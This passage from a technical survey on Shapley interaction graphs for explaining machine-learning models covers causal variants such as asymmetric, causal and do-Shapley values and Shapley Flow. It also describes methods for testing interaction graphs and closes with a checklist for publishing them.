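Even the last row is not a test for causation, because the calculation starts from an assumed causal direction. An edge of zero also doesn't mean that neither feature affects the other. In the middle column the edge is zero, although x2 causes x1. The edge of −0.8 appears because x1 affects the output only through x2, so setting x1 adds nothing once x2 is set. It doesn't come from an interaction in the model. In any two-feature game where one feature acts entirely through the other, their interaction is minus the first feature's whole effect.

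### Restricting the order of arrival

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, proposed a simpler way to use causal knowledge. They keep conditional removal but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. If x1 causes x2, the only permitted order gives x1 a value of 0.8 and x2 the remaining 0.2. If x2 causes x1, x2 gets 1 and x1 gets 0. The values still satisfy efficiency, linearity and dummy, but not symmetry.

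The method works even when only part of the causal order is known, because features with no known order can arrive in any order. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, used it to study relapse in 845 patients with colorectal cancer. They assumed that genes (G) affect disease stage (D), and left open how either relates to confounders (C) such as age. The permitted orders are therefore GDC, GCD and CGD, so the value of D is one third of what it adds to G alone plus two thirds of what it adds to G and C.

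Frye and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours. This result depends on conditional removal as well as the order. Features placed early receive credit for everything they help predict, whether they cause it or merely correlate with it.

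Asymmetric Shapley values are assigned to individual features, not pairs, so they don't provide edges for a graph. Calculating an interaction between x1 and x2 would require the model's output with only x1 known and its output with only x2 known, but adding the features in a single order produces just one of these. If an analyst draws asymmetric values on a causal graph, all the arrows come from assumptions about which features cause which.

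### Setting features by intervention

Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues introduced, average over all orders but remove features by intervention. In the example, the values are 0.4 for x1 and 0.6 for x2 if x1 causes x2, and 0 for x1 and 1 for x2 if x2 causes x1.

Heskes and colleagues compared the methods on two days in Washington, D.C., both about 13 degrees Celsius. The model predicted 6,117 bike rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. Marginal Shapley values attributed both predictions mainly to temperature, although 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season, and causal values divided it between season and temperature. The best division depends on the question, and Heskes and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to credit the root cause when events have a clear order in time.

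Few analysts know the complete causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues also accept a rough order of groups of features. For each group, the analyst states whether its correlations come from a hidden common cause or from features that affect one another. Setting one feature leaves the others in the group unchanged if they share a hidden cause, but if they affect one another, the others respond as they would under conditional removal. The R and Python software described in *shapr* (2025) takes the same inputs for causal values but needs only the order for asymmetric values.

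This scheme shows what the standard removal rules assume when read causally. Putting all the features in one group with a hidden common cause gives marginal removal, and putting them in one group with mutual effects gives conditional removal. Supporters of marginal removal don't read it causally, because they want to explain the program, in which overwriting one input does not change the others, rather than what would happen if the weather changed.

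Two edges in an interaction graph built with removal by intervention can thus have the same value but different meanings. One may show that the model combines two features, and the other that one feature acts through another. Comparing this graph with one built with marginal removal helps to tell the two cases apart for a single prediction, because one feature acting through another cannot create an edge in the marginal graph.

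### Putting credit on the causal arrows

Other methods assign credit to each arrow in the causal graph. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) treats an arrow as passing a cause's value to its effect. If the arrow is removed, the effect still receives the cause's old value, taken from a reference case. The algorithm switches the arrows from old to new values, following paths from the root causes to the output, and records how much the output changes. It then averages these changes over different orders of following the paths. The credit entering a feature always equals the credit leaving it.

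In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) also fix the value passed along one arrow without changing the others. They score each arrow only by what it adds to the arrows before it, averaged over orders in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. A feature's score is the sum of its outgoing arrows' scores.

The difference is visible in the example, with a reference value of 0:

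| Arrow | Shapley Flow, x1 causes x2 | Edge intervention, x1 causes x2 | Both methods, x2 causes x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between x1 and x2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| From x1 to the output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From x2 to the output | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

In Shapley Flow, the arrow from x2 to the output carries everything that passes through x2, including the 0.8 from x1, whereas in the edge-intervention method it carries only the 0.2 that x2 adds. An arrow's value does not measure the strength of a causal link. In the last column, x2 strongly affects x1, but the arrow between them has a value of 0 because the model does not use x1.

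Wang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a survival model fitted to health survey data from 9,932 people. For a 40-year-old compared with a 35-year-old, conditional SHAP gave age a value of −0.26, as if being older lowered the risk of death. Marginal SHAP gave +0.10 and asymmetric values gave +0.16. The person had low serum magnesium, which is more common in older people. In orders where magnesium came before age, the expected age was above 40, so learning the true age lowered the predicted risk. Shapley Flow avoids this because its graph has no arrow from magnesium to age. It also separates age's direct effect from its effect through blood pressure.

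Sun and colleagues object that Shapley Flow gives no credit to the part of a feature that its causes do not explain, such as the 0.2 in the example. This is true if the graph contains only the features, but Wang and colleagues add a separate node for the unexplained part of each feature. In the example, the arrow to x2 from its added node would carry 0.2.

Sun and colleagues' main example uses an inconsistent baseline. The feature x1 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, x2 is x1 plus an independent part with the same distribution, and the output is the larger of the two. For x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, they report that the edge-intervention method gives x1 a value of 1.5 and x2 a value of 0.5, while setting whole features gives 0.75 and 1.25. They conclude that x1 rightly gets more credit than x2. But their calculation starts from an output of 0 and then uses the independent part's average, 0.5.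 Using zeros throughout gives each feature 1, and using averages throughout gives each 0.5. The edge-intervention method still gives x1 more credit than setting whole features does, but not more than it gives x2.

### Exact values and interactions for causal models

Do-Shapley values, which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2022, also set features by intervention. Their payoff is the average of the real outcome Y, not the output of a predictive model:

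v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ].

Estimating the value v of every coalition takes a lot of work, but the causal graph makes many coalitions redundant. Suppose x1 affects x2, x2 affects x3, and x3 affects the outcome. Once someone sets x3, also setting x1 or x2 doesn't change the outcome. The eight coalitions therefore have only four different values, because v depends only on the last feature in the chain that has been set.

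*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, from February 2026, turns this into an exact algorithm. A coalition is defined as irreducible if each member has a path to the outcome that avoids all the other members. In the chain, the irreducible coalitions are the empty coalition and the three single features. Every other coalition has the same value as one of these. The algorithm starts with all features set and removes them one at a time, always choosing a feature whose removal leads to a new group of equivalent coalitions. It evaluates each group once, without listing all the coalitions.

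The running time is proportional to the number of irreducible sets, r. If the n features form a chain, r grows linearly with n, but it reaches 2^n if every feature affects the outcome directly and no feature affects another. Across causal graphs learned from 156 tabular datasets, r was often well below 2^n. If r is too large, the analyst can stop early and estimate the values. With r/2 evaluations, the median relative squared error was 0.000011, compared with 0.00088 for the same estimator without the graph.

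The method extends to interactions because the Shapley interaction index is linear. Each group of equivalent coalitions contributes its value times a weight that depends only on the sizes of the sets involved. The usual corrections then give the n-Shapley values. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* shows interaction graphs of increasing order for four datasets, using shapiq's usual sizes and colors and drawn over the learned causal graphs.

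In these drawings, the causal arrows come from the procedure that learned the graph, and the colored edges show the interaction values. In the chain, x1 and x2 would have a colored edge even if every effect were linear, because x1 acts through x2. A colored edge therefore does not show that two causes reinforce or weaken each other. Two features without a colored edge may still be joined by a causal arrow.

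### Wrong graphs and hidden common causes

All these results depend on the causal graph, and it may be impossible to detect a mistake in the graph from the data. If the two features in the first example are normally distributed, a linear model with x1 as the cause fits exactly as well as one with x2 as the cause. Yet switching the cause from x1 to x2 changes the interaction from −0.8 to 0 and the asymmetric value of x1 from 0.8 to 0.

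An arrow in a causal graph can change Shapley values even if its strength is zero. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that returns 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is 1. When it returns 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4. Adding a zero-strength arrow from x1 to x2 changes the asymmetric values to 0 and 1/2 but leaves the causal values unchanged. The edge-intervention method gives 1/6 and 1/3 because the arrow still restricts the order of the other arrows.

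Algorithms can learn causal graphs from data, but only with further assumptions. Martin and Haufe used one that requires linear effects and noise that is not normally distributed. The procedure in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* first finds a graph in which some arrows may have no direction, then assigns the missing directions one by one. In a dataset of Brazilian houses, the resulting graph treats the rent, the property tax and the cost of fire insurance as causes of the floor area, although paying more for insurance does not make a house larger. An interaction graph computed from this causal model would describe the model exactly but would be wrong about real houses. The paper uses the learned graphs to test its algorithm, a purpose for which such errors do not matter, and leaves the effect of wrong graphs to future work.

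Wang and colleagues drew their health graph by hand and describe it as an oversimplification. They argue that existing methods also make causal assumptions but leave them unstated. This is a fair defense of drawing the graph, since other people can then criticize its arrows, but the graph could still be wrong.

Hidden common causes create a different problem, because even a correct graph may not be enough to determine a feature's effect. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* gives an example in which a hidden factor U determines x, so that x always equals U. The outcome could be x − U plus noise, or just the noise. Because x − U is always zero, no amount of observed data on x and the outcome can distinguish these two cases. But setting x to 1 raises the average outcome by 1 in the first case and has no effect in the second.

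Statisticians call an effect identifiable if the causal graph and the data together determine it. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) allows hidden common causes only if the value of every coalition is identifiable, which is about a million conditions for 20 features. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* proves that checking the 20 single-feature interventions is enough. If the effect of setting each feature alone is identifiable, then so is the effect of setting any combination, and so are all the do-Shapley values and interactions.

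This check is quick, and the analyst can run it before fitting any model, but it applies only to the graph the analyst has drawn. If income and health share a cause that the graph omits, every intervention may pass the check and the estimated effects can still be wrong.

### Causes of the output and causes of the outcome

Martin and Haufe give an example in which a feature that does not cause the outcome helps predict it. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes, despite being told not to. Both diabetes and the carbohydrates in the breakfast raise the glucose reading, so a high reading is weaker evidence of diabetes after a large breakfast than after a small one. In their example, a reading of 135 implies a 66% probability of diabetes after an average breakfast with a carbohydrate value of 60, but only 0.3% after a breakfast with a value of 100.

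A good model has to use the breakfast in this way. The table shows the interaction in a model that gives the correct probabilities, for a patient with a reading of 135 and a carbohydrate value of 100. The probability is 15% when nothing is known.

| Payoff and removal rule | Breakfast alone | Glucose alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, conditional | 15% | 37% | 0.3% | −37 points |
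| Prediction, by intervention | 15% | 56% | 0.3% | −56 points |
| Actual diabetes, by intervention | 15% | 15% | 15% | 0 |

The strong negative edges describe the prediction correctly, but they would be false as statements about the disease, because a large breakfast does not protect anyone from diabetes. The edges remain even if the method is given the correct causal graph, as long as the payoff is the model's output. They disappear only when the payoff is the disease itself, since neither the breakfast nor the glucose reading causes diabetes in this example.

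Do-Shapley values are zero for both features here. Martin and Haufe consider this a flaw because the glucose reading is clearly relevant to the diagnosis, but zero is the right answer for someone deciding how to prevent diabetes.

The cc-Shapley method uses the observed value of the feature it scores and sets the other features by intervention. The breakfast then gets a value of zero, and the glucose reading keeps a positive association with diabetes. This helps find features that carry information about a disease without crediting features that only correct for noise. It still does not identify causes, because the glucose reading gets credit as an effect of diabetes.

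## Testing a graph before relying on it

An analyst can catch many errors in an interaction graph, though a mistake in a causal graph may be undetectable from the data. The first test requires only the graph and the value function. Later tests require a model with known interactions, new background data or human readers.

### Rebuilding the game from the graph

*HyperSHAP* computes its R² from the gaps between v and the sum of the graph's values inside each coalition. The reconstruction error is simply the sum of the squared gaps. For the loan example, the graphs give these estimates of v:

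| Known features | v | Shapley values only | Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | k-SII or Faith-Shap, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| A, B | 6 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| A, C | 8 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| B, C | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 28 | 12 | 6 |

All these explanations match the empty and full coalitions exactly. With three features, the regression that Tsai and colleagues use to define Faith-Shap gives the other six coalitions equal weight, so no efficient explanation of order 2 can have an error below 6. The explanation with the smallest total error isn't always the most useful. Shapley-Taylor matches each single feature exactly but is off by 2 points on every pair, while k-SII is off by 1 point on all six coalitions.

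A large error usually means that the game contains interactions among more than k features, in which case the error shrinks as k increases. A large error can also come from a mistake in drawing the graph. If the analyst puts Shapley values on the nodes and uncorrected SII values on the edges, the error is 88, much larger than with no edges. The full coalition, which should match exactly, accounts for 25 of the 88.

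With many features, the analyst can test the graph on a sample of small, medium and large coalitions that the estimator has not used.

Deletion tests, which remove the top-ranked features one after another, are a weaker check because they cover only a single chain of coalitions. In Oh's test on the wine data, the predicted probability changed by an average of 0.155 with the ranking from SHAP, 0.146 with the ranking from Oh's own method, and 0.148 with the ranking from LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a prediction. A random ranking gave 0.097. SHAP and LIME did as well as Oh's method even though their scores contain no separate interactions, so a good result in such a test provides little evidence about the edges.

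A more demanding test uses explanations of known cases to predict the model's output for a new one. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, mix the features of two real cases, add up the contributions from the two explanations, and compare the total with the model's output for the mixed case. Their method, iSHAP, divides the features into non-overlapping groups and gives each group one score. On a credit dataset, it reached an R² of 0.9, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for SHAP, LIME and n-Shapley values. The n-Shapley explanations gave a value to every group of features, which is enough to rebuild a game exactly, but they predicted mixed cases less well than iSHAP. An analyst who wants to apply a graph to similar cases should therefore test it on such cases.

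### Shapley residuals

In *Shapley Residuals* (2021), Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues measure what each feature's Shapley value leaves out. The eight loan coalitions can be drawn as the corners of a cube, where each edge adds one feature to a coalition. To compute A's residual, the method assigns A's marginal contribution to each edge where A joins and zero to all the others. If A always added the same amount, these numbers would be the differences between the corner values of some game. Otherwise no game fits exactly, and the method finds the closest one by least squares. A's Shapley value is the value of the full coalition in that game, and the residual is what remains on each edge after subtracting the game's differences.

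To compare features, Kumar and colleagues divide the size of the residual by the size of the original numbers, measuring both as the square root of the sum of squares. A result of zero means the feature adds the same amount to every coalition. In the loan example, the scaled residuals are 0.28 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.44 for C, so none of the three features has a constant effect, though A comes closest.

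Their example from real data is a small decision tree that predicts from the light level and the hour whether an office is occupied. For one reading, with a light level of 320 at hour 10, the predicted probabilities are:

| Known | Neither | Light | Hour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Light adds 0.16 if the hour is unknown and subtracts 0.24 if it is known. Its Shapley value is only −0.04, which makes light look unimportant, but its residual is large. An interaction graph would also reveal the problem, with an edge of 0.01 − 0.40 − 0.25 + 0.24 = −0.40.

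The meaning of a residual, like that of an edge, depends on the removal rule. A feature that enters the model additively has a residual of zero under marginal removal, but under conditional removal correlation alone is enough to make the residual nonzero. For example, in the additive model x1 + 3·x2 at the point (1, 1), each feature's conditional residual is twice the correlation in magnitude.

A residual does not show which features are responsible for it, so it works best as a warning next to a bar chart of Shapley values. Computing exact residuals also requires evaluating every coalition, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 features.

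### Planting interactions and looking for them

Reconstruction compares the graph with v, but testing whether the whole procedure finds real interactions requires a case with a known answer. Oh's benchmark, from August 2026, uses eight features and eight formulas. One formula is purely additive, and the others include x1 + x2 + 5·x3·x4, the three-way product 10·x1·x2·x3, an exclusive-or, and a rule that multiplies x1 and x2 only if x5 exceeds 0.5. The features are independent except in one scenario, where two have a correlation of about 0.8.

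Oh first computed interactions for the formulas themselves, then for random forests, boosted trees and neural networks fitted to noisy data from the formulas. This separates interactions in the data-generating process from those a model learned. Each combination used 3,000 training rows, 20 test cases and five random seeds.

The score is precision. If a formula has three interacting pairs, for example, the test takes the three strongest edges and counts the share that are correct. There are 28 possible pairs, so random guessing would find a single true pair less than 4% of the time. Averaged over the seven formulas with interactions, the results were:

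| Model explained | k-SII | TreeSHAP-IQ | Oh's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula itself | 1.00 | not applicable | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Boosted trees | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Neural network | 0.95 | not applicable | 0.86 |

Unlike k-SII, Oh's method uses only the context in which all the other features are known. Oh states that the method is slightly less precise at finding pairs.

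k-SII used every coalition, so the errors on fitted models do not come from sampling coalitions. They arise because the models have learned small interactions that the formulas lack, and these can exceed a weak true interaction. A false edge in this test can therefore be a correct description of the forest. An analyst who audits the model wants to see that edge, whereas one who studies the process behind the data would be misled by it.

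Graphs averaged over many cases were more reliable than graphs of single predictions. k-SII, TreeSHAP-IQ and Oh's method ranked the true pairs first in every scenario when their results were averaged over the test cases. Friedman's H-statistic, an older measure of interaction across a dataset, also ranked them first for the formulas and random forests, but its precision was only 0.54 for boosted trees and 0.15 for neural networks.

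Interacting pairs were harder to find in larger problems. When Oh hid five such pairs among 10 to 100 features, the five strongest k-SII edges included about four of them on average. A graph that shows only its strongest edges can therefore miss a real interaction even when the computation works as intended.

Xu and colleagues also test how well iSHAP recovers interacting groups of features from random formulas. On formulas with up to 10 features, they compare it with n-Shapley values and find that iSHAP recovers the groups more accurately. However, each formula is a sum of functions of non-overlapping groups, the only structure iSHAP can represent. n-Shapley values don't assume this structure, so the comparison favors iSHAP.

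iSHAP also builds an undirected graph of its own. It samples contexts for each pair, computes the second-order differences, and draws an edge only if a t-test rejects an average of zero. This removes many edges that are only noise, but it can also remove real interactions whose differences cancel out, as in the three-feature majority vote. With enough samples, the test will also accept interactions that are too small to matter. Significance is a reason to trust an edge's sign, and the analyst still has to decide whether the edge is large enough to draw.

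*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) trains models to perfection on an artificial language with a known grammar, which narrows the gap between the rules in the data and the rules the model has learned. Some interaction methods recovered the grammatical rules, but only in certain configurations, so good results with one configuration may not carry over to another.

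To adapt this test to a particular dataset, an analyst can keep the real feature values, replace the outcome with a formula that contains a few chosen interactions, and retrain the same type of model. The graph fails the test if the chosen pairs are not among its strongest edges, or if other pairs have edges of similar size. If it fails, the analyst can apply the explanation method directly to the formula to see whether the method or the fitted model is responsible.

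### Changing the background data

Under marginal removal, a new sample of background rows gives a slightly different graph. To measure this, Oh kept a random forest fixed and explained each of 10 cases 10 times, using new background samples. The k-SII values of the true pairs had a standard deviation of 31% of their average, so an edge with a value of 3 would typically move by about 0.9.

The rankings of the pairs had a Kendall correlation of 0.77 between repeats, where 1 means an identical order. About 11% of comparisons between two edges therefore came out in the opposite order. Many of these reversals must have involved weak edges, because only 2 of the 28 pairs truly interacted in this scenario, so they are less serious than the percentage suggests. A reader should still ignore small differences in rank.

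Oh's own method was somewhat more stable, with a correlation of 0.86. But in the main benchmark it used 200 background rows while k-SII used 100, so the larger sample may explain the difference. TreeSHAP-IQ gave identical results every time because it uses the branch weights stored in the trees. This repeatability doesn't show that it is accurate, and its precision in the recovery test was slightly lower than that of k-SII.

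Small samples can also create interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg explained a nearest-neighbor classifier trained on US travel data, using 500, 5,000 and all 133,549 training rows to compute each value of v. With 500 rows, the explanation contained intermediate-order interactions that partly vanished with 5,000. Using all the rows changed little more. One way to test a graph for this problem is to recompute it with several new samples and then with a much larger one. An important edge fails if it changes sign, drops out of the strongest edges, or shrinks steadily as the sample grows.

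Changing the removal rule is a different kind of test because it also changes what the graph measures. In Oh's scenario with correlated features, conditional sampling lowered the precision of Oh's method on fitted models to 0.79 for random forests and 0.84 for boosted trees. On real data, it also changed the ranking of individual features. The Kendall correlation with the ranking from marginal sampling was about 0.8 for insurance charges but only 0.47 to 0.58 for California house prices, where latitude and longitude are strongly correlated. Such a change does not show that either graph is wrong, but an analyst whose conclusion holds under only one rule should say so.

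### Finding out what a negative edge means

An edge can pass all these tests and still mislead a reader about how two features act. In Oh's OR and AND examples, the edge is −0.25 both when x1 and x2 can replace each other and when x2 blocks x1. The table adds the separate effects of the two features:

| | OR, both high | AND, x1 high and x2 low |
|---|---|---|
| v with nothing known | 0.75 | 0.25 |
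| v with x1 known | 1 | 0.5 |
| v with x2 known | 1 | 0 |
| v with both known | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25 | 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 |
| Effect of x1 alone | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Effect of x1 when x2 is known | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of x2 alone | +0.25 | −0.25 |

The two cases differ only in the effect of x2. In both, x1 raises the output by 0.25 on its own and by 0 once x2 is known, so information about x1 and the edge cannot distinguish them.

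Oh's taxonomy builds this distinction into six labels. It compares a feature's standalone effect, with nothing else known, to its in-context effect, with everything else known. It also uses the combined effect of all the other features when this one is missing. The rules apply in the following order:

1. *Inactive*: the standalone and in-context effects are both negligible.
2. *Standalone*: the two effects are nearly equal.
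3. *Reversed*: they have opposite signs.
4. *Amplified*: the in-context effect is larger.
5. *Redundant*: the in-context effect is smaller, and the other features push the output in the same direction as this feature, by at least half the difference between the two effects.
6. *Gated*: the in-context effect is smaller, and the other features do not make up for the loss in this way.

"Negligible" means at most a tenth of the output's standard deviation by default. "Nearly equal" means differing by at most that amount or a tenth of the larger effect, whichever is greater. In the OR case, x2 raises the output by 0.25, which is more than half of the lost 0.25, so x1 is redundant. In the AND case, x2 lowers the output, so x1 is gated.

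To test the labels, Oh used formulas for which the right answer follows from the logic of the rule, such as an AND with one condition unmet. The table gives the accuracy on fitted models when different amounts of information are available:

| Information used | All labels | Redundant | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII: the feature's own effect and its edge | 0.49–0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus the sign of all other features' combined score | 0.88–0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
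| The same as the first row, plus the sign of the partner's own effect | 0.91–0.94 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Oh's own method | 0.86–0.88 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The third row assumes that the analyst already knows which feature is the partner. In practice, the analyst would have to identify it from the strongest edge, which sometimes failed in the recovery test. Gated features remained difficult for every method that could detect them.

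A graph with signed node values contains most of this information. The k-SII node values are +0.25 and +0.25 in the OR case, and +0.25 and −0.25 in the AND case. If an edge has the opposite sign to a feature's node, the feature at the other end of the edge weakens it. In that case, nodes with the same sign suggest redundancy, and nodes with opposite signs suggest gating. This rule is less dependable in larger games, where k-SII node values also contain corrections for other interactions. Readers can't distinguish redundancy from gating if the graph omits the nodes or colors them all alike.

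The labels can hide interactions between features. In the loan example, the standalone effects of A, B and C are 6, 4 and 2, and their in-context effects are 8, 6 and 8. If a difference of 2 points counts as relevant, all three features are labelled as amplified, which hides the overlap of −4 between A and B when C is unknown. The labels also depend on the threshold for relevance. Labels for fitted models agreed with those for the true formulas 95% of the time at the default threshold, but only 60% to 70% of the time when Oh lowered it to a hundredth of the standard deviation. Oh therefore recommends reporting the threshold with every explanation.

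### Comparing the graph with known structure

Nobody knows the true interactions in a large language model, so researchers sometimes check whether the measured ones match what linguists know about language. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) reports this check for the text models GPT-2 and BERT and the speech model wav2vec 2.0. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025) is a later version of the study.

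The measure is based on the Shapley-Taylor index but does not average over contexts. The 2024 version defines it by removing two tokens (words or parts of words), first separately and then together, while keeping the rest of the text. The second-order difference is calculated for the model's whole output vector, and its size is divided by the size of the original vector. The result has no sign, so it cannot distinguish synergy from redundancy.

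In both text models, position affected interactions most. Interactions weakened as two tokens moved farther apart and as the pair moved farther from the word the model had to predict. Singhvi and colleagues therefore compared pairs at the same distances when they tested for an effect of grammar. They measured grammatical distance by the number of links between two words in a diagram of the sentence's structure. All the statistically significant correlations were negative, meaning that grammatically closer words interacted more, and the pattern was stronger in BERT than in GPT-2.

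Idioms such as "break a leg", whose meaning does not follow from the separate words, also tended to have stronger interactions. This held fairly consistently across distances in BERT, but in GPT-2 it appeared mainly when the words were farther apart and farther from the prediction.

The speech results were consistent with phonetics. The sound of a vowel depends heavily on the consonants around it, and neighboring slices of audio interacted more near a boundary between a consonant and a vowel than near one between two consonants. Consonants pronounced with a more open mouth, which resemble vowels, also generally interacted more with their neighbors, except for the "w" sound.

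These patterns make it unlikely that the measured interactions are pure noise. They are weak evidence that the values are faithful to the models, because grammar and phonetics describe the data rather than the models. A model might predict words well without combining them as a linguist would, and an accurate graph of that model would fail the test. An inaccurate method could also pass by responding to something correlated with grammar.

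Strong and weak interactions are also both easy to explain after the fact. BERT's interactions were stronger within idioms but weaker between pieces of the same word, although those pieces also depend on each other for meaning. Singhvi and colleagues suggest that pieces of a word are easy to predict from context. This may be right, but the opposite result would have seemed just as natural. In a better test, researchers would state the expected pattern in advance and repeat the measurement on a network with random weights, which has learned no grammar. If the pattern appeared there too, it would come from the method or the architecture.

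Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that a graph is right, since two methods can share an error. For the insurance model, Oh instead compared the in-context effect of smoking with the change in the prediction after switching a person's smoking status, and found a correlation of 0.96. This is better evidence than agreement between methods because the change in the prediction comes from the model itself, but the two quantities are similar enough that a high correlation was likely.

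### Testing the graph on readers

An accurate graph can still fail if people misread it, and there is little research on this. In *FINCH*, Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025) tested an interactive display with five machine-learning experts. The display shows a curve of predictions for one feature, not a Shapley graph, and redraws the curve as the user adds other features, each time using only real cases similar to the one being explained. In the bike-rental data, for example, the rush-hour peaks disappear when the user specifies that the day is a weekend.

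After a guided introduction, the experts used FINCH on their own to answer questions about diabetes risk. They gave it 82 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, an excellent score, but all five struggled with the view that separates a feature's main effect from its interactions. Only three eventually felt they understood it. Readers of an interaction graph must make the same distinction between nodes and edges. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the display improved anyone's decisions.

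Users' confidence is not a safe measure of success either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reports inflated confidence over 3,735 interactions with a risk-assessment interface in which only the version of the Shapley explanation changed. The 37 participants included five professional fraud analysts. The paper does not attribute the inflated confidence to inexperience alone, because many participants knew machine learning and Shapley values well.

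Other evidence about readers is indirect. Xu and colleagues show an n-Shapley explanation with 2,516 values for one COVID-19 patient's predicted survival. Age and hypertension together add 7.8 percentage points, while the group of age, hypertension, diabetes and race subtracts 9.0. Few readers could draw a conclusion from such a list. iSHAP reduces the explanation to six groups, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether people understand those better. Oh did not run a user study, and Kumar and colleagues leave open whether people can use residuals to make better decisions.

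None of these studies shows that people understand a model better from a Shapley interaction graph than from a bar chart. An analyst can run a small test before publishing a graph. Colleagues who have not seen the values of v could use it to estimate the output for a few coalitions, or to say whether one feature replaces or blocks another. If their answers are no better than with a bar chart, the graph needs a clearer design or isn't worth including.

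### A checklist for publishing a graph

A published graph should come with the following information, in the caption or a short note:

- **Output:** the case or dataset, the quantity explained and its unit, and the value with no features known.
- **Removal:** the rule for missing features, the source and number of background rows, and any strong correlations.
- **Index:** its name, the explanation order, and whether pair values are whole or halved.
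- **Computation:** whether the values are exact, the number of model evaluations if not, and the uncertainty of the main edges.
- **Drawing:** the scale, the meaning of colors and arrows, and the threshold for leaving out edges, with the sum of the omitted values. *HyperSHAP* warns readers that weak interactions may be missing from its graphs, but readers also need the number.
- **Fit:** the reconstruction error or R², and the coalitions used to calculate it.
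- **Stability:** how much the main edges change with new background samples.
- **Main edges:** the values of both nodes, and the smallest and largest second-order differences across contexts.
- **Scope:** whether the graph describes one model or is meant to describe the process behind the data, and the causal graph behind any causal claim.
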